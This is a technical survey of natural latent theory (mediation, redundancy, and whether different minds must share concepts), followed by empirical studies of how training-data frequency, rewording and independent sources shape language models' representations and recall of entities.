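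One argument for the hypothesis is that people learn words from very few examples. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so there are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting such images into those with a dog and those without. A learner with no preference among the rules would need about $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples to find the right one. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that people usually learn what "dog" means from one to five examples. They must have noticed dogs as a group before anyone taught them the word, and different people must have noticed nearly the same group.

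People have similar brains and senses, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other kinds of minds. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for mathematical conditions under which two minds must agree, however different they are inside.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same observations $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, called a *latent*. If the observations are rolls of a loaded die, the latent could be the die's bias. (These latents are unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.) Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions that a latent $\Lambda$ may satisfy.

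The first is *mediation*. For anyone who knows $\Lambda$, the observations carry no further information about each other:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n\mid\Lambda)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid\Lambda)$$

The die's bias satisfies this. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn from a run of sixes that another six is likely, but someone who knows it learns nothing about the next roll from earlier ones.

The second is *redundancy*. Each observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, at least approximately:

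$$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i$$

Here $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_i$. It is zero if $X_i$ determines $\Lambda$. For example, $\Lambda$ could be the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which almost any small patch of the bicycle's frame reveals.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. In *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws green and purple lines on a sheet of paper and gives Bob a copy of only the green ones. Bob then adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because they explain everything the pictures have in common (mediation) and each picture contains all of them (redundancy). Adding Alice's purple lines to the latent would break redundancy, since Bob's picture doesn't show them, and leaving out a green line would break mediation.

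Some sets of observations have no natural latent. For example, three flips of a biased coin have none, because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. A thousand flips have an approximate natural latent if we treat the first 500 and the last 500 as two observations, because either half gives a good estimate of the bias. Such grouping matters a great deal for texts about an entity.

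### Why other minds must have the latent too

The first theorem is that a mediator determines a *redund*, which is any variable that satisfies redundancy. If $\Lambda_B$ satisfies mediation and $\Lambda_A$ satisfies redundancy over the same observations, then anyone who knows $\Lambda_B$ can work out $\Lambda_A$.

With two observations and no errors, the proof starts by fixing $\Lambda_B$ at one value. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are then independent. By redundancy, one can calculate $\Lambda_A$ from $X_1$ alone or from $X_2$ alone, and the two results always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so $\Lambda_A$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda_B$.

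The theorem survives small errors. If mediation fails by $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits (measured by how far the true distribution is from the factorised one) and redundancy by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The redund is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The batches are independent given the coin's bias, so mediation holds exactly, and knowing the bias can leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the redund.

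The second theorem builds on this to give a condition that guarantees translation between minds. It assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, that they can divide the observations in the same way, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

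The "if" part follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" part, $X_1$ is itself a mediator, because anyone who knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. $X_2$ is a mediator for the same reason, so Bob could use either as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which means it is redundant.

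Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain at least as much information as Alice's, and it may contain far more. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Neither theorem shows that a mind will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect that it will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so it suits a system that can pass along only limited information. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so it suits a system that must not depend on any single observation. They did not prove that natural latents will be used by neural networks or under any particular training method.

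### What takes the place of many instances

Dogs fit the theory well because there are many of them. A single dog may be atypical, with only three legs for example, so *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses large random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the observations. Any such group gives a good estimate of the general properties of dogs, and these properties are the natural latent.

That is a latent across objects, but the theory also allows latents across the features of a single object. For example, any panel of a car's body shows the car's colour, and a laboratory could sequence a tree's genome from any of many small pieces of the tree. Wentworth and Lorell have suggested that latents across objects correspond roughly to nouns and latents across features to adjectives, though they have not settled how the two fit together. If redness is a latent over the parts of a marker and also over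 the parts of a car, the theory has to explain what makes it the same property in both. That puzzle motivated the theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*.

There is only one Eiffel Tower, so a latent across objects is unavailable. The theory does need many observations, but they can all be of the same object, and they can come from at least three sources.

The first is the object's parts. Nearly any girder shows that the tower is made of iron, just as any panel shows a car's colour.

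An object's states at different times can also share a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system in which part of the state stays fixed over some period while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. The fixed part should then be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last. A tower's shape and location stay fixed in this way, while the weather and the crowd around it don't. For a person, the fixed part would include their genome and birthplace but not their mood.

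Separate texts about the object are another source of observations. A language model trained only on text has no other access to the tower, so each page about it is one observation. The candidates for a natural latent are whatever many pages each reveal. Reports of the tower's location repeat even though there is only one tower, which answers the worry that nothing repeats when an object is unique.

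### A birthplace in many texts

An example with invented numbers shows how this works for a single fact. The example doesn't come from Wentworth and Lorell. Suppose a composer was born in one of 16 cities, all equally likely beforehand, so her birthplace $\Lambda$ has 4 bits of entropy. Many texts mention it, and each independently gives the right city with probability 0.95 and otherwise names one of the other 15 at random.

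Mediation holds exactly, since for anyone who knows the true city, one writer's mistake reveals nothing about another's. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains after reading one text:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)=\underbrace{0.05\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.05}+0.95\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.95}}_{\text{is the text wrong?}}+\underbrace{0.05\log_2 15}_{\text{if so, which city?}}\approx 0.286+0.195\approx 0.48\text{ bits}$$

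The first theorem implies that any other model that fully explains why the texts agree must determine the birthplace to within $2\times0.48=0.96$ bits out of 4, which is a loose guarantee. If each observation is instead a group of three texts, the remaining uncertainty falls to about 0.017 bits, and the guarantee tightens to about 0.03 bits. A few independent reports therefore make the birthplace very nearly a natural latent.

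This no longer holds if we change the example in either of two ways. First, suppose only one text gives the birthplace. Every other text then leaves all 4 bits of uncertainty about it, so redundancy fails completely. A model may still learn the fact from that one text, but a second model isn't guaranteed to, because it can explain everything the texts have in common without the birthplace.

Now suppose the texts all copy a single biography, which is right with probability 0.95. One text still leaves 0.48 bits of uncertainty about the birthplace, but reading more no longer reduces it. The true birthplace also stops being a mediator, because someone who knows it can still learn from one text what the others say. The exact natural latent is now *what the biography said*.

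| How the birthplace appears | Uncertainty given one text | Uncertainty given three texts | What the texts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reports | 0.48 bits | 0.017 bits | very nearly the birthplace |
| Copies of one biography | 0.48 bits | 0.48 bits | what the biography said |
| One text only | 4 bits, from any other text | 4 bits, from any three others | nothing about the birthplace |

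In the copying case, two models could agree perfectly on the wrong city. Kripke's story about Gödel has the same structure, because every text that credits Gödel with Schmidt's proof comes from the same false report.

### Why some facts are easier to share than others

When the reports of the birthplace are independent, no variable is an exact natural latent. Any text might name any city, so readers of two different texts can't be certain they will reach the same answer. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this problem to earlier work in information theory. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured the largest variable that two observers can each calculate with certainty from their own observation. In 1975 Wyner measured the simplest variable that makes the two observations independent. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal, and a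 little noise is enough to make them differ. If two people see the same fair coin flip, they share 1 bit by either measure. If one of them has a 1% chance of seeing a random replacement instead, their mutual information is still 0.955 bits, but the amount they can both calculate with certainty drops to zero.

Any useful prediction about entities must therefore rest on the approximate version of the theory. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out how small the errors can be. For two observations, it measures redundancy error by what the second observation still adds about the latent after the first, and derives the following rule using mutual information $I$, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another:

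$$I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)=I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

The left side is the total redundancy error, and the last term on the right is the mediation error. In the birthplace example, two independent texts together reveal 3.88 bits about the birthplace and share 3.16 bits with each other, and the mediation error is zero. The total redundancy error is therefore 0.72 bits, or 0.36 bits per text.

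More text shrinks this leftover for a fact like a birthplace, but not for a quantity on a continuous scale. Suppose one model estimates how much visitors like the Eiffel Tower from a large set of reviews, and another does so from a separate set of the same size. Pooling the sets would double the sample and halve the variance of the estimate, which would add half a bit of information however large the sets are. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* finds the same half-bit for a die with unknown bias and concludes that observers with different views of the world never hold exactly the same concept.

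Half a bit isn't much, since pooling the reviews would narrow the margin of error by only about 30%. Still, the contrast suggests that models should agree most closely on facts with a fixed set of alternatives, such as a birthplace, spouse or country, and somewhat less closely on matters of degree.

### Predictions for language models

The predictions below are inferences from Wentworth and Lorell's theorems and from the birthplace example. Wentworth and Lorell do not derive predictions about named entities in language models.

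Models should agree more about an entity when more independent sources have covered it. Twenty reporters who each checked the facts should increase agreement more than a thousand copies of one press release, which amount to a single observation. The number of times a name appears in training data is therefore only a rough proxy for the amount of independent coverage. A good test would hold the number of mentions fixed and vary the number of independent sources.

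Agreement should also be greatest on the facts that many texts repeat. Two models should both represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris, since nearly every page about it includes this fact. They are less likely to agree on the name of a painter who worked on it and is mentioned in only one local newspaper. For an obscure footballer, the repeated facts may be little more than a name, a country and a sport, and the theory gives reason to expect agreement only on those.

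The natural abstraction theorems give no reason to expect models to converge on anything about an individual beyond a name and a list of properties. A natural latent over texts about Steve Waugh must explain everything those texts have in common, and a list of all the repeated facts, including his name, would do that. The lists for Steve and his twin brother would overlap heavily, and models should agree on the difference between the brothers only as far as many texts report it.

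Finally, agreement should weaken when training data differ. The second theorem assumes that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations. A model trained on Polish sports pages and one that has never seen any won't predict text about a Polish ski jumper in the same way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they agree about him, but they may still agree about Paris. Two models trained on the same web pages come much closer to meeting the assumption, though their agreement may reflect the shared pages more than the entities themselves.

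### Small differences in prediction

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows by example that a small difference in training data can cause a large difference in latents. The theory's developers found the example while looking for a theorem that would rule this out. In it, a channel takes in a million-bit message and puts out another of the same length. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$.

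Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the standard measure, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. But Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and Bob's contains nothing, even though both latents satisfy the conditions almost perfectly.

The analogous case for entities would be two long pages about someone called Michael Jordan. One model treats both pages as describing the basketball player, so it predicts that they have a lot in common. Another treats one page as describing a namesake and predicts that they have almost nothing in common. A single sentence could change either model's prediction, but until then their latents are very different. Models are probably most vulnerable to this problem when a name is ambiguous or the person is obscure.

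One possible repair is to use a natural latent made by redrawing each observation at random given the others. With such latents, Alice and Bob's conclusions about the messages differ by about 100 bits instead of a million. The developers later proved that this works in general, but with an error bound that gets worse as the number of observations grows. Another possible repair is to assume that both agents look for latents in one true distribution, which neither can observe completely. It's also possible that two models trained on real text rarely differ so extremely. Nobody has measured how close two language models come to meeting the assumption for a particular entity.

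### Equal information without equal geometry

Even when every assumption holds, the theorems guarantee only that two latents contain the same information. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of a gas whose temperature, pressure and density can all vary. Any two of these quantities determine the third, so an observer who records temperature and pressure has the same information as one who records pressure and density, even though their records look different.

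The same is true of the composer's birthplace. One model might arrange the 16 cities as on a map, with neighbouring cities close together. Another might give each city an arbitrary code, so that Paris is no closer to Brussels than to Tokyo. Each model's representation would still determine the other's, so the theorem would be satisfied even though the distances have nothing in common. The same would hold if one model used a single neuron for each city and the other spread every city over thousands of neurons. The theorems therefore do not predict whether two models will have similar geometry, and dissimilar geometry would not refute them.

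Critics have made a stronger version of this point using functions from cryptography that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were Alice's scrambled by such a function, it would contain the same information, but no one could translate it. People who say that different minds share concepts usually mean that translation would be fairly easy, and the theorems do not establish that. Wentworth has accepted this criticism. The extreme case seems unlikely for current language models, because experiments, rather than the theory, show that simple linear maps can extract many facts from an entity representation.

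### Disputes over what counts as an observation

The theory depends on how one divides the world into observations. If a biography gives the composer's birthplace in only one sentence, the birthplace is not redundant across sentences, though it may be redundant across whole biographies. A stronger example comes from physics, where two particles might always be both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Either particle's position then determines which side both are on. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. These two numbers carry no information about each other, so the redundancy disappears even though the particles have not changed.

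Wentworth replies that space and time provide a strongly preferred division, since a mind's senses don't mix distant regions at random. Redescribing what happens inside one region doesn't change the result. The critics doubt that this is enough, because the centre of mass is an ordinary quantity that combines two places. The problem is milder for language models, because training text usually arrives as separate documents and the theorem needs only one division that both models can use. It is still difficult to decide when two documents are independent, since web pages often copy and paraphrase each other.

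Another objection is that some information can be recovered only from many parts together. It is impossible to tell from one atom whether it belongs to a dog or an elephant, or from one girder what shape the Eiffel Tower is. The same can be true of texts. A reader might learn from one page that the composer was born in the same city as her teacher, and from another where the teacher was born. The reader needs both pages to work out the composer's birthplace.

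Larger groups of observations help here, because most large collections of texts about the composer would contain both pieces. One proposal is to require only that the latent can be recovered from a random sample of the parts, perhaps 2% of them. The obvious way to make this precise fails for artificial codes in which any 2% of the parts are enough to recover a message but a smaller sample gives no information about it. Such codes need enormously complicated parts, so limiting the size of each part might solve this, but the problem was still open when the proposal's developers discussed it.

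The third objection is that natural latents are too easy to find. The green lines in Alice and Bob's pictures are a natural latent, but nobody else has any reason to care about them. If three friends have written about a family's holiday cottage, the colour of its door may be a natural latent over their texts. The world contains far more latents of this kind than any model can store. A partial reply is that some latents extend over much more of the world than others. The features cats share are relevant wherever there are cats, while one cat's genome matters mainly to those who deal with that cat. By this standard, the Eiffel Tower should be a shared concept, unlike the colour of the cottage door. However, this preference for widespread latents is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theorems.

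### Does a language model have such a latent?

The theorems concern agents that explain their observations with an explicit hidden variable. A language model has weights and activity, so applying the theorems to it requires choosing which part of these counts as the latent. One choice that always satisfies mediation is the model's activity at the tokens of a text it has read. When the model continues that text, the text can affect the continuation only through this activity, so the activity is a mediator between the two. By the first theorem, it must determine anything that is redundant across the text and its continuation.

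This conclusion is correct but not very informative, because the activity at all those tokens together normally still contains the wording of the first text, and a complete copy of the text would also be a mediator. The theorem doesn't imply that the model gathers the facts about the composer at the last token of her name. The evidence for that comes from experiments on subject enrichment. The theory would predict it only if limits on a model's size or training pushed the model towards the smallest mediator, which no one has proved.

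Wentworth and Lorell describe the natural latent conditions as a first step. The theory's developers write in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, the research programme behind it, that they do not yet know what the next step will look like. They have also discouraged people from applying the theory directly to language models.

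## How often must an entity appear in training before a model represents it well?

If a model learns about an entity from what its training texts repeat, it should better represent the entities those texts cover more. Training text covers entities very unevenly, so we can test this within a single model. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training data of OLMo-2-13B. The developers of the OLMo models publish the training data as well as the weights. A few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often, while the vast majority appear far less. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar long tail for 2,000 entities of five types in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo data.

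How often a country is mentioned also correlates with its size (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could often tell which of two countries is larger by picking the one it has read about more. Right answers about an entity don't always come from a good representation of it, so it helps to look at the representation directly.

### Counting names that occur together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked how often a subject and its attribute must occur together before a linear map can recover the attribute from the subject's representation. They tested three models (OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J) on 24 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, such as a country's capital or a person's mother.

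For the OLMo models, Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 names, using the same sequences the models were trained on. A sequence containing both "France" and "Paris", for example, counted as one co-occurrence. Such a sequence might not say that Paris is the capital, but earlier work had found co-occurrence to be a fairly accurate substitute for checking. Because OLMo's developers publish unfinished versions of the models, the researchers could match the counts to the text each model had processed at eight points in training. For GPT-J, they counted co-occurrences within whole documents, which gives counts a few percent higher when applied to OLMo's data.

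They fitted one linear map per relation and scored it mainly by *causality*, the share of cases in which an edit calculated from the map changes the model's answer as intended. For example, one edit makes GPT-J say that Miles Davis played the guitar. The other available score, how often the map and the model predict the same token, can be misleadingly high because an early version of a model may give the same answer to every prompt.

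Causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and attribute occurred together. The correlation was 0.66 with the frequency of the subject and 0.59 with that of the attribute, so text that connects the two seems to matter more than how famous either one is. Above a certain average count, causality was nearly perfect:

| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences above which causality exceeds 0.9 |
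|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

The smallest model needed the most exposure, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The thresholds held throughout training. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the total, already had good linear maps, so the correlation probably doesn't just reflect models getting better at everything during training.

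Each count is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so the threshold of 1,000 doesn't mean that every entity needs 1,000 mentions. A few very common pairs can raise the average far above the typical count. If nine capitals each co-occur with their country 100 times and a tenth does so 10,000 times, the average is 1,090, although nine of the ten pairs are far below the threshold. A model can also recall facts with much less exposure. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt included five examples. The linear map for that relation had a causality of only 44%, so the model must recall these facts partly in a way that the map doesn't capture.

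Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because testing one would have required retraining models on altered data. They also didn't study how the wording of a fact affects its representation, though they guess that wording matters little.

### Estimating frequencies in another model's training data

If frequency shapes the linear maps, it should be possible to estimate frequency from them. Merullo and colleagues tested this by training a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how often a name such as "The Beatles" appeared in OLMo-7B's training text. Its inputs were the quality scores of the linear maps, OLMo's accuracy, and OLMo's confidence in the right answer. For relations not used to train the forest, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than with accuracy and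 confidence alone.

The OLMo estimator was correct for 65% of names when applied to GPT-J, which had learned from a different dataset. Using only accuracy and confidence gave 42%, and always guessing the average gave 31%. The GPT-J estimator was correct for 49% of names when applied to OLMo, compared with 41% for both alternatives. Estimates of how often two names occur together were barely better than guessing the average when going from GPT-J to OLMo, at 68% compared with 67%.

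Individual estimates vary a lot in accuracy. For Caroline Bright, the mother of the actor Will Smith, the estimate was 59 occurrences and the true number was 48. Princess Diana's name appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, but the estimate was 5,826 starting from Prince William and 131 starting from Prince Harry.

So frequency affects two separately trained models in somewhat similar ways. As with the known-entity latents, this isn't evidence that the models represent the Beatles similarly.

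### Invented people with one biography or five

Testing whether repetition causes better representations requires control over the model's training data, which is easiest with fictional people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. Each biography has one sentence per attribute, drawn from about 50 possible wordings. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT and works for Meta.

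Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on nothing but these biographies. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people, such as which company Anya worked for, and tested it on questions about the other half. The architecture and training settings stayed the same while the biographies changed:

| Text about each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
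|---|---|
| One biography, attributes always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, attributes always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

The first model had memorised its training text well enough to predict the first token of each attribute in a biography with more than 99% accuracy, but it couldn't use this information to answer questions. A model more than five times as large failed in the same way, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

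To find out what had gone wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to predict all six attributes from the model's activity at six points in each biography, each just before an attribute. With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied biographies, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly at the first point, before the text had stated any of them, because the attributes had become part of the model's response to the name. When the probe saw only a person's name, its accuracy closely tracked how well the model answered questions.

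### Why rewording works better than repeating

Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, whatever clues it uses. If Anya's biography always gives her birth date, birth city, university and field of study before her employer, those details together identify her as well as her name does. The model can then learn a rule such as "whoever was born on October 2, 1996 and went to MIT works for Meta". Repeating the same page in training only reinforces this rule. A question about Anya's employer contains her name but none of the other clues, so the model can't use the rule to answer it.

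If the sentences change order between versions of a biography, the employer is sometimes the first fact given, with only the name before it. Only the name can predict the employer in every version, so the model learns to connect the two. The redundancy condition for a natural latent would also pick out this connection, because each version of the biography reveals it.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with biographies in which the birth date always came before the birth city, while the order of the pairs varied. The probe for the birth city became much more accurate once the date had appeared, so the model was still relying partly on the date. Replacing "she" with the full name in every sentence also raised the accuracy of the employer probe at a position well before the employer's name, from about 1% to just over 50%, even with one biography in a fixed order.

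A fact that appears 1,000 times on the web probably appears in many different wordings, which could explain why Merullo and colleagues found such a strong correlation without looking at wording. Their guess that presentation matters little may hold for well-covered facts but fail badly for a person described on one page that hundreds of sites have copied.

### Why famous people help with obscure ones

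How often a person must appear also depends on who else is in the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li took a dataset with one biography per person and added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia text instead of the celebrities didn't have this effect.

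Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues suggest a reason in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They trained small transformers on a similar set of invented people, never repeated a biography exactly, and tested facts about each person with sentence patterns the model hadn't seen for that person. Learning had three phases. The model first learned which cities and companies were common overall. Its performance then stayed for a long time at the best level possible without knowing anything about any individual. It began to learn facts about particular people only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

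During the plateau, the attention heads learn to attend from the attribute back to the name. Until they do, the error signal from a wrongly predicted employer spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name, so learning is slow. To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch but made it use attention patterns from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared.

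Attention that finds one person's name will find anyone's, so the model can learn this step from celebrities and then use it for everyone. Zucchet and colleagues varied how unevenly people appeared by giving person $i$ a share of the biographies

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha=0$ makes everyone equally common and $\alpha=1$ gives a very steep long tail. The plateau was shortest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.8. But an uneven distribution also slows the learning of facts about the rarest people. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards worked better than any fixed distribution.

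As soon as the models learned facts about people in their training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people they had not seen, though with less confidence than for those they had. Later fine-tuning on new biographies damaged what the models knew about the original people within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones.

### Mentions, wordings and independent sources

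These experiments use small models and artificial text. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary training in *LMEnt*, where they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia. They labelled mentions of entities throughout the text, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The number of text chunks that mention both a fact's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such chunks, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

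Frequency didn't fully determine which facts the largest model knew. Between checkpoints, it forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times (5.2%) and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer (8%). Among the most frequent facts, it did better on those whose training text more often named both entities instead of using words like "he" or "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, but it agrees with the effect of full names in the synthetic biographies.

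Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, controlled exposure directly in a more realistic setting. They mixed texts about fictional entities into the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 210 billion tokens of mostly web text. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the fictional facts and adjusted how often the texts about them would appear. After training, the model answered 25% of questions about these entities correctly. Because the entities are fictional, the model must have learned these facts from the inserted texts. But the method was designed to reach a target, and the result doesn't give a minimum number of mentions.

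Repeating the same documents can also harm a model that has finished its main training. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about particular entities for 100 passes. The model's predictions of the documents kept improving for a while and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. In the same study, the strongest predictor of whether a model would learn updated facts about an entity was how often that entity had appeared in the original training. Models learned little or nothing new about rare entities.

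None of this work separates the number of mentions from the number of independent sources. Merullo and colleagues would count a thousand copies of one press release as a thousand co-occurrences. Gottesman and colleagues count chunks from a single encyclopedia. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) is stricter and counts individual sentences that probably state the fact, but two such sentences may still come from the same source.

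The synthetic biographies separate exact repetition from varied restatement, but not independent sources from paraphrases of one source, because all five biographies of Anya come from the same error-free list of attributes. The five paraphrases were still enough to connect the attributes to her name, so a model doesn't need independent sources to form an entity representation. Five paraphrases of a mistaken biography would presumably connect its errors to her name just as well.

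As in the birthplace example, independence should instead affect accuracy and agreement between models. A direct test could use invented people who each have the same number of differently worded biographies. For some people, every biography would copy the same errors, while for others the errors would arise independently.

### Which entities have their own latent?

Another way to look for an entity representation is to check whether a sparse autoencoder has a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues tried this with Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a name, took the five most active latents at the name's last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the entity.

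Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many areas. But the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To see what decides this, the researchers tested 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods each, and compared the results with how often each word appears in text like the autoencoder's training data. Common ones nearly always had a latent and rare ones nearly always lacked one. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

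$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of latents that ever become active. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million of these, so its cutoff was a little rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

This cutoff depends mostly on the dictionary, not the model. All three dictionaries described the same model, but each had a different cutoff. The three curves nearly coincided once the researchers adjusted for the number of working latents. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven more specific ones. A dictionary can also represent an entity without a separate latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together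 identify New York City.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, showed the same dependence by retraining an autoencoder without changing the model. They further trained an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2B on text chosen for its similarity to physics papers. Its latents then covered many more of the rare words in physics papers than the latents of an autoencoder trained further on general web text. The gain was in single words, many of them technical terms, but rare names should benefit in the same way.

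*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that only its strong activations fit the label. The borough test doesn't check for this, since it counts an entity as covered if a latent's description singles it out.

Frequency may well affect how the model itself represents a borough, but this test can't show it, because the autoencoders learned from a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data. The same boroughs were rare in both.

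### Rare facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model that fails a question about an obscure person may never have stored the answer, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these cases apart in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

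To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence, or to answer a question placed after the same text. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two asked where Oasis first played and two asked who first played at the Boardwalk, each in a different wording. The model answered every question eight times. The score for a question $q$ is

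$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Calderon and colleagues call a fact *encoded* if the model scores above 0.5 on either of the two storage tests, and *known* if it scores above 0.5 on all four questions.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Smaller models encoded fewer. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

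For rarity, Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most-viewed. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Multiplying the rows gives the share of all facts that the model both encoded and recalled, about 60% for the least-viewed pages and 84% for the most-viewed. Most of this difference comes from recall, because if the model had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would have risen by only about 3 points.

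The definitions somewhat exaggerate the problem. A fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known, so a fact the model has learned weakly will tend to count as encoded but not known. This probably affects rare facts more. Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often an entity appears in training, and even the rarest facts here come from a Wikipedia page, which developers are likely to include in the training data. The 94.5% is therefore weak evidence about a footballer whose only coverage was in a local newspaper.

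Still, the pattern closely resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's first model, which could complete Anya's biography but couldn't answer when asked where she worked. By Calderon and colleagues' definitions, that model would count as encoding nearly every fact but knowing very few. Large models may store rare facts in a similar way, tied to the surrounding text and only weakly to the name. Calderon and colleagues studied only the models' answers, and nobody has checked this inside the models themselves. They found that rewording a question made no detectable difference to accuracy, so the missing context seems to matter more than the wording.

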